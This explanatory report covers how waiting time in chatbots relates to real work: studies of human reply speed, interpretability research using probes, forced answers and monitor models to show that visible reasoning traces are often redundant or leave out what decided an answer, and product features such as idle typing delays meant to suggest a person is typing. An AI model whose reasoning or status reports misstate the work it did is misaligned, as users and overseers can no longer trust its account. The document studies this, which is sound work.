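People can also use speed to guess who is answering. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied this at a meal subscription company where an AI tool began suggesting replies to the human customer service agents, who could send, edit or ignore them. The study covered 138 agents and over 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. With the tool, agents replied 22% faster, their messages showed more empathy, and customers' messages became more positive by the end of the chat.

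Fast replies could backfire when a fully automated chatbot had spoken to the customer first. If the chatbot failed to understand the customer and a human agent then replied very quickly, the customer suspected they were still talking to the bot. In these conversations, slower human replies improved customers' mood.

The suspicion was partly wrong, because a person had taken over. But it wasn't baseless, because an AI tool may have written the words that the person sent. The customers were also using speed to judge whether a human had read their message, rather than taking a pause as a sign of hard work. A reply that arrived faster than a person could type was reasonable evidence that no human had read it.

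The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on the tool as a whole. The company gave agents access to the tool on different dates, and the researchers' *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that those dates were unrelated to the agents' experience or earlier speed. This supports a fair comparison of agents with and without the tool. But the tool changed both what agents wrote and how fast they wrote it, and nobody assigned chatbot failures or reply times at random.

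The appendices suggest that after a chatbot has failed, a company could either deliberately slow down the AI-generated suggestions or tell customers that a human agent is handling the chat and that the AI only offers suggestions. Slowing the suggestions would leave customers to infer from the pace that a person is there. Telling them directly would avoid the wait and also disclose the AI's part in the reply.

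## Measurements inside models: how much displayed reasoning changes the answer

Researchers examine a model partway through its reasoning trace to find out how much of the trace was redundant. They mostly study models with published weights, because outsiders can't read the internal state of a closed commercial model.

### Three ways to examine an unfinished trace

Suppose a model writes 100 sentences of reasoning about a multiple-choice question with four options, then picks B. A researcher wants to know how early in the reasoning someone could have predicted B.

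One method is to cut the trace short and force an answer. For example, the researcher keeps the first 20 sentences of a 100-sentence trace, then adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening words of a reply, so that the next token has to be the answer. The researcher then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. If B already has 95%, the other 80 sentences made little difference to the choice. Repeating this at many points in the trace shows when the answer settled.

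The researcher can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The researcher records the activations from many finished traces, labels each trace with the model's final answer, and trains the probe to predict that answer from the activations in the first part of the trace. After five sentences of reasoning on a new question, the probe might predict B, even if none of those sentences favors it.

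Finally, a second language model, called a monitor, can read the first 20 sentences and report which option the first model seems to have chosen, or that it can't tell yet. The researcher instructs the monitor not to solve the question, so its report shows what a careful reader could learn from the text so far. If the probe or the forced answer indicates B long before the monitor does, the answer was predictable well before a reader could tell it from the text.

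### Recall questions and hard science questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps.

On the recall questions, the probe's prediction and the forced answer often matched the model's final answer from the first sentences of the trace, well before the monitor could identify it. Probes predicted the final answer better than chance even while the model was still processing the question.

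The researchers measured the gap by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the trace grew. A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became predictable from inside the model.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
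| GPT-OSS 120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1. It is smaller for GPT-OSS, whose gap on hard questions was still about half its gap on easy ones.

This measure compares rates, so it can be near zero even if one method stays ahead of the other throughout. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces on the hard questions, at least one of the two methods, the probe or the forced answer, was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses. Some answers to hard questions were therefore predictable early too.

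One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted an answer that fits an older version of the language. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. A user would have seen similar deliberation in both traces, but only the Python trace changed the answer.

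Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the recall questions, larger models' answers were generally predictable earlier, probably because they store more knowledge. If traces don't get shorter as models improve, more of each trace could become redundant.

### Whether a predictable answer is a decision

Correctly predicting a model's answer early on doesn't show that the answer was already fixed, just as correctly predicting a jury's verdict from the opening statements doesn't show that the jury had already decided.

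*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic with carried digits. Probes could read information about the carries at many points in the trace, even before the model could answer with it. When forced to stop and answer, the model usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace.

A probe might also detect the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the eventual answer from the same position, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A researcher who saw a probe succeed just before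 the right answer appeared could easily have concluded that the model had settled on that answer, when the probe had only detected the next word.

But the same researchers got the opposite result on ordinary exam questions with another model, Qwen3-8B, using the kind of probe Boppana and colleagues used. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could read it even before the trace had mentioned any option. The researchers couldn't say whether the model, the task or the probe caused the difference. They did not find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1, but there they used a weaker probe that was given only 64 tokens at a time.

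In *Reasoning Theater*, both the probes and the forced answers showed the recall result. Forcing has a weakness too, because it makes the model commit when it might otherwise have gone on to change its answer. When the two methods agree, as they did on recall questions, that is fairly strong evidence that the rest of the trace was unnecessary for the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had already settled on it internally.

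### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They studied three open models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the hard science questions. For each sentence they calculated how much it raised the model's confidence:

gain from a sentence = confidence after it − confidence before it

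They call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on one set of math problems, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle in one jump. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached the boundary 13% to 23% of the way through the trace, depending on the set of questions, and gpt-oss-20b 43% to 68% of the way through. In a one-minute trace written at a steady speed, Gemma's answer would usually settle within the first 14 seconds and gpt-oss-20b's between about 26 and 41 seconds.

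The researchers then tested each part of the trace by changing some of its numbers by between 1 and 5. They used gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. In one version they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, corrupted before the boundary | Same answer, corrupted after it |
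|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early text clearly matters more. But the comparison favors the version with late errors a little, because the model could still read the whole correct derivation above them, while in the version with early errors it had no later text that might have repaired the damage. Changing half the late numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using the late text, even though the original late text had not changed the answer.

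In many traces, the model reached a temporary answer with some confidence and then replaced it before the boundary. These traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Some of the extra length was evidently useful.

A reader can't tell where the answer settled by looking for signs of doubt. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after that point as before it. In products that show the trace, a line that reads like a second thought may therefore come long after the answer has settled.

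*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* excluded traces in which the model answered correctly without any reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also excluded traces in which different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because the confidence score couldn't separate them. This problem affected about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's 90 AIME traces, so Gemma's AIME result rests on few examples.

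The first two exclusions remove the questions that least needed reasoning. Chatbots answer many simple questions in everyday use, so the redundant share there could well be larger than in these results.

### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends mainly on how hard the question is. Scalena and colleagues found that the model's family mattered more.

The two teams probably disagree partly because they used different questions. Boppana and colleagues compared questions the model could often answer from memory with questions that needed working out, while Scalena and colleagues had removed most of the first kind. Among questions that all need some reasoning, differences in training may easily matter more than differences in difficulty. Scalena and colleagues' three models also came from three developers, whereas the two large models in *Reasoning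 Theater* showed the same direction of effect. Both conclusions could be right for the questions each team studied. To judge how much of a particular wait was useful, a user would need to know about both the question and the model.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a third test, in which the researchers cut traces at ten points and measured the probability of the final answer at each. For nearly all their models, the average probability kept rising toward the end, and they concluded that the models were using their traces. This may not contradict the other two tests, because an average can rise smoothly even if each answer settles in one jump, as long as the jumps come at different points. The test is good evidence that the traces weren't wholly redundant, but it can't show how much of each trace was redundant.

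### Checks that rarely change the answer

Much of the text that reasoning models write after first reaching an answer is checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analyzed 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. They used another language model to mark each possible answer in the traces, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

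More than 90% of the passages after the first answer left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. These passages used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models did more of this checking on easier problems, where there were fewer errors to correct.

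Other researchers found similar proportions. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks two open models made after an answer mostly repeated their earlier reasoning. This is worse than merely confirming it, because repeating a calculation the same way is likely to repeat any mistake.

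Checks that only confirm an answer are still useful if they could have caught a mistake, and models can sometimes find mistakes. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted a single error in a chain of arithmetic or algebra and asked a small model to find the earliest wrong step, which it often did. The gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points in *First Try Matters* means that checking corrected a net total of roughly one answer in every 30 to 70. That could justify waiting an extra half a minute for a tax calculation, but not for a trivia question.

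Redundancy is also much easier to see after the trace is complete. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) defines the "hindsight-optimal" length of a trace as the point where the final answer first appears. Finding that point requires knowing which answer was final, because a model that first reaches 408 may later find an error and switch to 418.

Long checks may also help through training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on sample solutions that contained either one candidate answer or six, with the same total amount of text. The models trained on solutions with six answers scored about 4 points higher. Almost all the gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. They suggest that seeing several routes to an answer teaches a model to solve new problems better. A developer could therefore have a good reason to train on text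 full of checks, even if the model then produces similar checks that do little for the user.

### What happens when reasoning stops early

If the end of a trace is redundant, a provider should be able to remove it and answer sooner. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The provider can stop the trace once the model is confident enough, block words such as "wait" that tend to start another check, or reward the model during training for reaching a correct answer in fewer tokens.

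*Reasoning Theater* reports that stopping the model's reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on recall questions and 30% on hard science questions, at similar accuracy. The detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 give different pairs of numbers, presumably because they use other confidence thresholds. A summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, gives a saving of up to 68%. The 68% figure is more informative because it comes with a stated loss of accuracy.

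| Study and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy after stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, recall | 68% | 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues, hard science | 50% | 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, math, quick rule | 39% | 89% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, math, cautious rule | 26% | 98% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues, logic puzzles | 6% | 86%, down from 97% |
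| Kang and colleagues, math | 24.5% | within 2.9% of the original |

A 68% saving would shorten a one-minute trace on a recall question to about 19 seconds and lose about one in 33 correct answers. On the logic puzzles, stopping slightly early saved almost nothing and made many more answers wrong. Nagle and colleagues' method shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average across math, science and programming tasks.

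None of these methods finds the right stopping point every time. In some of Scalena and colleagues' tests, the probe marked the answer as final too early in as many as 21% of traces. They also point out that text late in a trace might help with a follow-up question, which their tests didn't measure. A provider may let its model continue after the answer has settled because it can't safely identify that point. Redundant reasoning alone is therefore poor evidence that a company is padding the wait on purpose.

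### Backtracking and changes of mind

Some of the visible deliberation accompanies changes in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each place where a trace showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden insight. They compared these marks with the probe's confidence in 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on recall questions. In 215 of those traces, confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These had 2.0 marks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6.

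The counts show that such moments are about twice as common when the probe is less confident. This is weaker than the claim in *Reasoning Theater* that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief. A confident trace could still contain a "wait" that changed nothing, as the "New World Order" example suggests.

The timing was also inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's recall traces, reconsiderations were twice as likely shortly after the probe's confidence shifted. That pattern disappeared on hard science questions, and in GPT-OSS the text seemed to change before the probe's confidence did. The results depended on how large a shift had to be to count and how many steps ahead the researchers looked. A single expression of doubt is therefore weak evidence of real uncertainty, though a trace with many of them is more likely to reflect it.

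### Long traces, hard questions and wrong answers

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested how closely the length of a model's reasoning trace follows the time people need. The final version used seven kinds of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens, both within each kind and between kinds. Arithmetic needed the least and puzzles with colored grids the most.

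The match is loose. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed the data and found rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for individual models on the grid puzzles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) calls the link between trace length and problem complexity "brittle", based on models trained from scratch. According to Wang, critics of the original study also noted that raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks. De Varda and colleagues reply that traces can match the effort of human thinking without being faithful accounts of how a model reached its answer.

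Wang's main finding is that the models' failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones, about twice as long on average on the grid puzzles. Hard puzzles produce both long traces and mistakes, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. The models' traces were still longer on failed attempts. People who solved a puzzle, however, had usually spent longer on it than people who failed, partly because some of those who failed gave up quickly.

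People who have learned from experience that persistence helps may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a model's persistence. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so the evidence compares different models and doesn't show what happens when one model thinks longer. On a third task, about relations between things, longer traces correlated with success in one analysis and with failure in another, and each model had made only five to eight mistakes.

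Reasoning length can also reflect something other than difficulty. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) describes giving reasoning models a version of psychologists' implicit bias test, in which people sort words into paired categories. The models used more tokens when the pairings went against common stereotypes. Lai interprets the extra tokens as effort, and people show a similar delay. A longer pause could therefore reflect associations a model picked up in training rather than extra care over the user's request.

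### When more reasoning makes answers worse

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Part of the fall could occur because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. To show that extra reasoning does harm, a study has to follow the same question as the reasoning gets longer.

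*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) records each time a model's answer flips between right and wrong at different token budgets. Longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. Of the two models compared, R1-32B continued to benefit from extra tokens for longer than s1-32B, so no single length is best for every model. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) suggests that repeated self-revision may cause models to abandon correct answers, since each revision gives them another chance to do so.

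*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates this harmful kind of overthinking from the merely verbose kind, which wastes tokens but leaves the answer alone.

Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that thinking reduced several kinds of basic mechanics error by factors of 3 to 5. But it lowered recent Qwen models' scores on some tasks, and one of these models wrote 21 times as many tokens with thinking on. Thinking helped Google's recent Gemini models a great deal in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), which tested them on diagrams with numerical answers. For each tenfold increase in tokens, the size of answer that models could get right half the time grew more than a thousandfold.

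These findings are reasonably consistent if extra reasoning helps while a model still has steps left to calculate and becomes risky once it has reached the answer. However, much of the evidence of harm comes from small open models and from tests that set the amount of reasoning artificially. Developers have since trained models to stop sooner, so the harm may be rarer in current products.

### Useful computation that the text doesn't show

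Models also do work that never appears in their traces. Each token passes through many layers of computation, but the text records only the token that comes out. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that the number of layers a token needs may be a better measure of effort than the number of tokens.

On recall questions, a probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer as soon as the model had read the question, so much of the useful computation had apparently happened before the first visible word of reasoning. A reader would have seen three rounds of comparing options but not that earlier computation.

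De Varda told MIT News that reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the model reaches the correct answer, and concluded that the real computation probably happens outside language. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely lowered performance. It also reports that a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati wants researchers to stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking".

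That proposal may go too far. Answers in Scalena and colleagues' experiment got much worse when the early numbers were wrong, so the text before the boundary contributed to the answers. But a trace can also leave out what decided the answer. Han and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the feature of the prompt that had swayed them. A product could display every token of such a trace as the model wrote it, and the user still wouldn't learn why the model chose that answer.

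## Observation of products: typing delays, timers and status messages

While users wait, most commercial chatbots show a timer, a summary, a playful verb or three moving dots rather than the model's full reasoning trace. Their makers' help pages often explain what these displays are for. Some customer service platforms also explain how to make a bot wait longer than it needs to.

### Delays that operators can set

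ChatBot.com sells software that companies use to build customer service bots. The bots show a typing indicator and pause before each message, for 2 seconds by default, though operators can set the pause anywhere from 0.1 to 10 seconds. In *Delay*, a help page updated in June 2025, Kocur explains that the pause gives people time to read, especially when a bot sends several messages in a row, and that the indicator shows more is coming and adds "a more human-like feeling". The reading time benefits visitors whether or not they value the human-like feeling. Operators can't apply the delay to answers from the platform's AI Assist feature, so it probably delays mostly prewritten text.

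ChatLab, a similar platform, delays text that a language model has already written. According to ChatLab's *Human-Like Messaging*, an undated help page that was online in November 2026, the model first generates the full reply. The software then splits the reply into sentences and shows a typing indicator before each one, for 5 seconds by default and 200 at most. At the default setting, a six-sentence reply appears in full 30 seconds after the model has finished it, and the whole wait is idle. Outsiders would normally need server logs to establish this, but ChatLab describes it openly.

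Operators must switch this feature on. Its stated purpose is "creating the impression that someone is actively typing a response". ChatLab suggests pauses of 5 to 7 seconds for sales bots "where a thoughtful pace is desired", and recommends leaving it off for support bots whose users expect immediate, complete answers.

ChatLab also expects a conversational pace to build rapport with visitors. Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment supports that idea only for people new to chatbots, and most visitors to a shopping site have probably used one by now.

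NiCE sells a platform called CXone to large customer service centers. Its Smart Typing setting determines how long the typing indicator stays on the screen based on the message, including its length and any images. NiCE's *Smart Typing*, an undated page online in July 2026, says this "helps make your bot seem more like a real person". Because the delay is calculated from the message, the bot must have the message ready before the pause begins. Smart Typing is on by default, so an operator who never opens the settings adds idle delay without choosing to.

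The typing dots come close to a false report of work, because nobody is typing. Visitors who know they're talking to a bot may read the dots as "wait", much as they read the word "Thinking", but those who aren't sure could take them as evidence of a person. The developers of compar:IA had a milder aim when they added pauses to stored answers, since their visitors already knew that a machine had written the text.

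### No known idle delay in the leading chatbots

No known document shows OpenAI, Anthropic or Google adding idle delay to its main chatbot. Several of OpenAI's recent changes reduce the wait. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from October 7, 2026, GPT-6 could begin answering while it was still thinking or using tools, so that people can start reading before the full answer is ready. In January 2026, the company had shortened its models' thinking because it saw that users preferred faster responses.

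The lack of a documented delay is weak evidence that none exists, though. ChatLab describes its delay because its customers are operators who want one, and the people who wait are the operators' customers. OpenAI's customers wait themselves, so the company would have little reason to publish such a setting if it had one.

OpenAI also has a possible motive to add delay, because it sells speed. Since September 29, 2026, a $500-a-month plan has included the Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra in some ChatGPT products, and a company that charges for a fast service doesn't want the ordinary one to be too quick. But OpenAI doesn't need idle delay to keep the ordinary service slower, because putting more users on each chip already does that and, unlike holding back finished answers, saves money.

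### What the timers count

Claude shows the word "Thinking" beside a timer. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page current in December 2026, the timer shows "how long Claude has been processing". The same reasoning trace would therefore show a shorter time on a faster service. The page doesn't specify whether the timer starts when the user presses send or when the model starts work. If it starts at send, the time shown includes any wait in a queue.

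ChatGPT has labeled answers with the time a model "thought". OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how to choose a thinking level but doesn't define that time.

ChatGPT has sometimes reasoned without showing any sign of it. Until September 2026, its Instant setting could automatically pass a hard question to a reasoning model. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that people who selected Thinking by hand would see a thinking trace even if the reasoning was brief, but that ChatGPT might not show one for brief reasoning if Instant had made the switch. OpenAI has since retired automatic switching for its Plus and Pro plans, except for safety purposes.

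Because GPT-6 starts answering early and may keep reasoning afterwards, a very quick first word also no longer rules out long deliberation, even with a slow model. The work done by the GPT-6 Pro option is even harder to judge from response time, because since October 16 it has been able to run several agents at once on different parts of a task. Users can open each completed task to see what that agent did, which is better evidence of work than a timer.

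The same release notes describe two small changes that distinguish kinds of waiting a timer would show identically. The iPhone app now shows when it is waiting for an internet connection. In voice conversations, ChatGPT uses short spoken phrases to say it is searching, which is true as long as a search is running.

### Traces, summaries and fixed phrases

When Anthropic first let Claude think at length before answering, it showed users the thought process "in raw form", arguing that this would make answers easier to understand and check. Users of the Claude app now get an expandable summary instead. Developers who build on Anthropic's newer models don't get even the summary unless they ask for it.

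A summary can accurately convey a trace's main ideas and still hide how repetitive the trace was. A good summary of DeepSeek-R1's "New World Order" trace, for example, would probably mention the comparison of options only once. That would make it less tedious to read but remove the best visible clue to redundant reasoning. Anthropic's help page recommends the summary for "verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion", which seems too hopeful because even the full trace can omit what decided an answer.

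The Claude app marks one kind of gap in the thinking it displays. If Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the thinking as potentially harmful, the display stops there with a message that the rest isn't available.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's display a "Thinking trace" but doesn't specify whether it is raw text. It is more likely a summary, because OpenAI withholds the raw text from developers. ChatGPT's reasoning models may also begin by briefly stating what they plan to do, and users can add instructions while the model works. Because this statement describes intended steps, it isn't false if the model later does something else, but someone who rereads it after the answer arrives could easily mistake it for a list of completed steps.

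Whoever runs an open-weight model has its whole reasoning trace. In August 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run them on their own machines or through a hosting company. A product built on a host such as Together AI can therefore show the full trace, a summary of it or nothing.

Some tools fill the wait with words unrelated to the task. In January 2026, Google's programming tool, Gemini CLI, displayed loading phrases by default and let users replace the standard ones with their own list of "witty phrases". Its current settings offer tips, witty comments, both or neither, and the default is now "off".

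Anthropic's Claude Code displays a verb beside a rotating symbol while it works. Classmethod's *I felt soothed by Claude Code's Spinner Verbs* notes that Anthropic hasn't published the default list, so it's unclear how the tool picks from it. Users can replace the list. In *Customizing Your Claude Code Spinner Verbs*, Daniel Miessler's AI assistant, Kai, describes how Miessler put in 635 phrases drawn from favorite books, military service and a coffee habit. Claude Code will then display "Caffeinating..." while it edits a file. Nobody is likely to believe that, so an absurd verb may mislead people less than a plausible one such as "Checking", which could also come from a fixed list.

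ChatGPT goes further with pictures. Since September 2026, some users have been able to play the game Snake while it generates an image.

Anthropic is also testing short progress updates that some models write between tool uses. In its example, the update is that a program never refreshes an expired login token and that the model is editing a named file to fix this. The command to edit a file comes next. A developer can compare the update with the command, so this is one of the few displays in which a false report would be easy to catch.

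### Choosing the effort or skipping the wait

ChatGPT users can now choose, within limits, how much the model reasons. A slider runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, with the upper levels depending on the plan, and free users get a Think button. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which introduced both controls, OpenAI wrote that higher effort "should feel like the model is taking extra time". The phrase refers to consistency of tone rather than a staged delay. One model now handled both quick and slow answers, and OpenAI didn't want users to feel they had been handed to another.

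Claude offers five effort levels on its recent models, from Low to Max. Higher levels take longer and use up a subscriber's allowance faster. On the newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, app users can choose a lower level but can't turn thinking off.

A model may think less than the user's selected level suggests. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think at all, whatever the level. ChatGPT also automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to an older model at Medium when they reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

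In January 2026 Google added an "Answer now" button to the Gemini app that lets users cut a wait short. Reports differ on what it does. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button when you want a faster answer* describes it as giving a quicker answer without switching models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026) quotes Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for Gemini, as writing that the answer comes from the 3 Flash model. Woodward is the better authority. If he is right, a user who presses the button after a minute with a stronger model gets an answer from a faster one, and the minute of reasoning may be wasted.

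The table sorts these features by what they convey accurately and by the mismatch they risk.

| Feature | What it conveys accurately | Mismatch it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Typing dots before a finished reply | More text is coming | Idle delay, and a false report if visitors believe somebody is typing |
| Thinking timer | Seconds elapsed | Idle delay if it runs during a queue, and redundant reasoning |
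| Summary of the trace | The main ideas in the trace | Redundant reasoning, and a false report if it describes a check that never ran |
| Statement of the plan | What the model set out to do | False report, if read later as a record |
| Progress update beside a tool command | A step that a log can confirm | False report, though an easy one to catch |
| Rotating status words | The program hasn't finished | False report, if taken literally |
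| Effort level | The setting the user asked for | Redundant reasoning |
| Snake game | The image isn't ready | None |

None of these features reveals how much of the reasoning was redundant, which a company could hardly know during the wait.

### ChatGPT's shortened thinking

An effort label can stay the same while the model does less work. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe such a case with GPT-5.2 Thinking. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately lowered the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings and accidentally lowered it for Extended. It made another small cut to Standard on February 3 and restored Extended the next day. For 25 days, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than the same setting had given them before. OpenAI adds that thinking times aren't directly comparable across models, so the meaning of a label or timer reading may not carry over to a new model.

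Some users had already suspected that they weren't getting the reasoning they had selected. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from around the end of 2025, people who had chosen GPT-5.2 Thinking described instant answers without the usual note of how long the model had thought. One had first assumed that only the interface had changed. Users couldn't tell from the missing note alone whether that was the case or they weren't getting the reasoning they had selected.

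Faster service raised the same suspicion in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, a Hacker News discussion from February 2026. Commenters pressed OpenAI staff on whether the company had changed "juice" levels, their word for reasoning effort. Faster chips and shorter reasoning both make an answer arrive sooner. One commenter suggested rerunning a benchmark, which is good advice for developers but doesn't much help people who only use the chat window.

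Other users complained in *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation* that the model was too slow, reporting about 4 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes 75 seconds, compared with less than 6 at the 54 tokens a second calculated earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard service. A reply in the thread listed several possible causes, including deeper reasoning, long conversations, peak load and a struggling browser. The last two would lengthen the wait without any extra reasoning.

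### The dispute over Claude Code

The largest dispute of 2026 was about Claude Code. In February, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, made high effort the tool's default, and began letting the model set its own thinking time. It also stopped showing thinking text in the interface. In early March, it lowered the default effort to medium.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that a senior director at the chip maker AMD then posted a long complaint on the programming site GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". The complaint included an estimate that the depth of thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February. Many users suspected Anthropic of scaling the model back to save money or to free chips for newer models. Anthropic denied that the changes were related to a shortage of computing power.

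Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the thinking text was "a UI-only change." He wrote that it did not affect the reasoning and made responses faster because no summaries were needed. Anyone who analyzed the session files on their own computer would find the text missing and might wrongly conclude that the thinking had stopped.

Cherny offered two explanations for the reported 67% fall: the model had begun setting its own thinking time, and the default had changed to medium. The medium default can't explain the fall, because Cherny dated that change to March 3 and the complaint put the fall in late February. The change in how thinking time was set, the missing text or something else could still explain it, but the dispute never settled how much each contributed.

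Anthropic later published its own investigation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which confirmed that something had gone wrong. It traced the complaints to three changes:

- The medium default lasted from March 4 to April 7. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
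- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to keep text short lowered scores by 3% on one test.

The model had done the reasoning, and a timer would have counted it correctly, but the bug made the software throw the result away before the next step could use it. This doesn't fit any of the three mismatches.

Users were right that the tool had got worse, but the investigation found no evidence for their explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic had announced the medium default in a message inside the tool, but not everyone noticed it. One person replying to Cherny hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they had lost perhaps a day of work.

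Anthropic lowered Claude's default effort because, at high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen, which made real work look like a breakdown. Buell and Norton's travel site suggests another remedy, showing users more of the work as it happens. Anthropic had instead just hidden the thinking text. That may have made the long waits look worse, though Anthropic doesn't draw this connection in its investigation.

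After the complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and set the newer Opus 4.7 one level higher. Its documentation now gives medium as the default for Opus 5.5. Users can't tell from the word "medium" whether the model reasons less or gives worse answers than before, since a newer model may do more at the same level.

Hiding the text also made it harder for users to check the model's work. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature instead of text. Several people who answered Cherny had been using the thinking text to catch mistakes early. One ran programs that scanned it for warning signs, such as the word "pragmatic", and interrupted the model as soon as they appeared. In that person's experience, the word meant a shoddy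 repair was coming. Another had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant thoughts and then do the right thing.

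## Checks on claimed work: billed tokens and models' own statements

Users who can't read a model's reasoning still receive claims about it. The bill lists how many reasoning tokens the model wrote, and an answer may include a statement such as "I checked this twice". Investigators can check both claims if they have access to a record of what the model did.

### Why a provider could gain by overcounting

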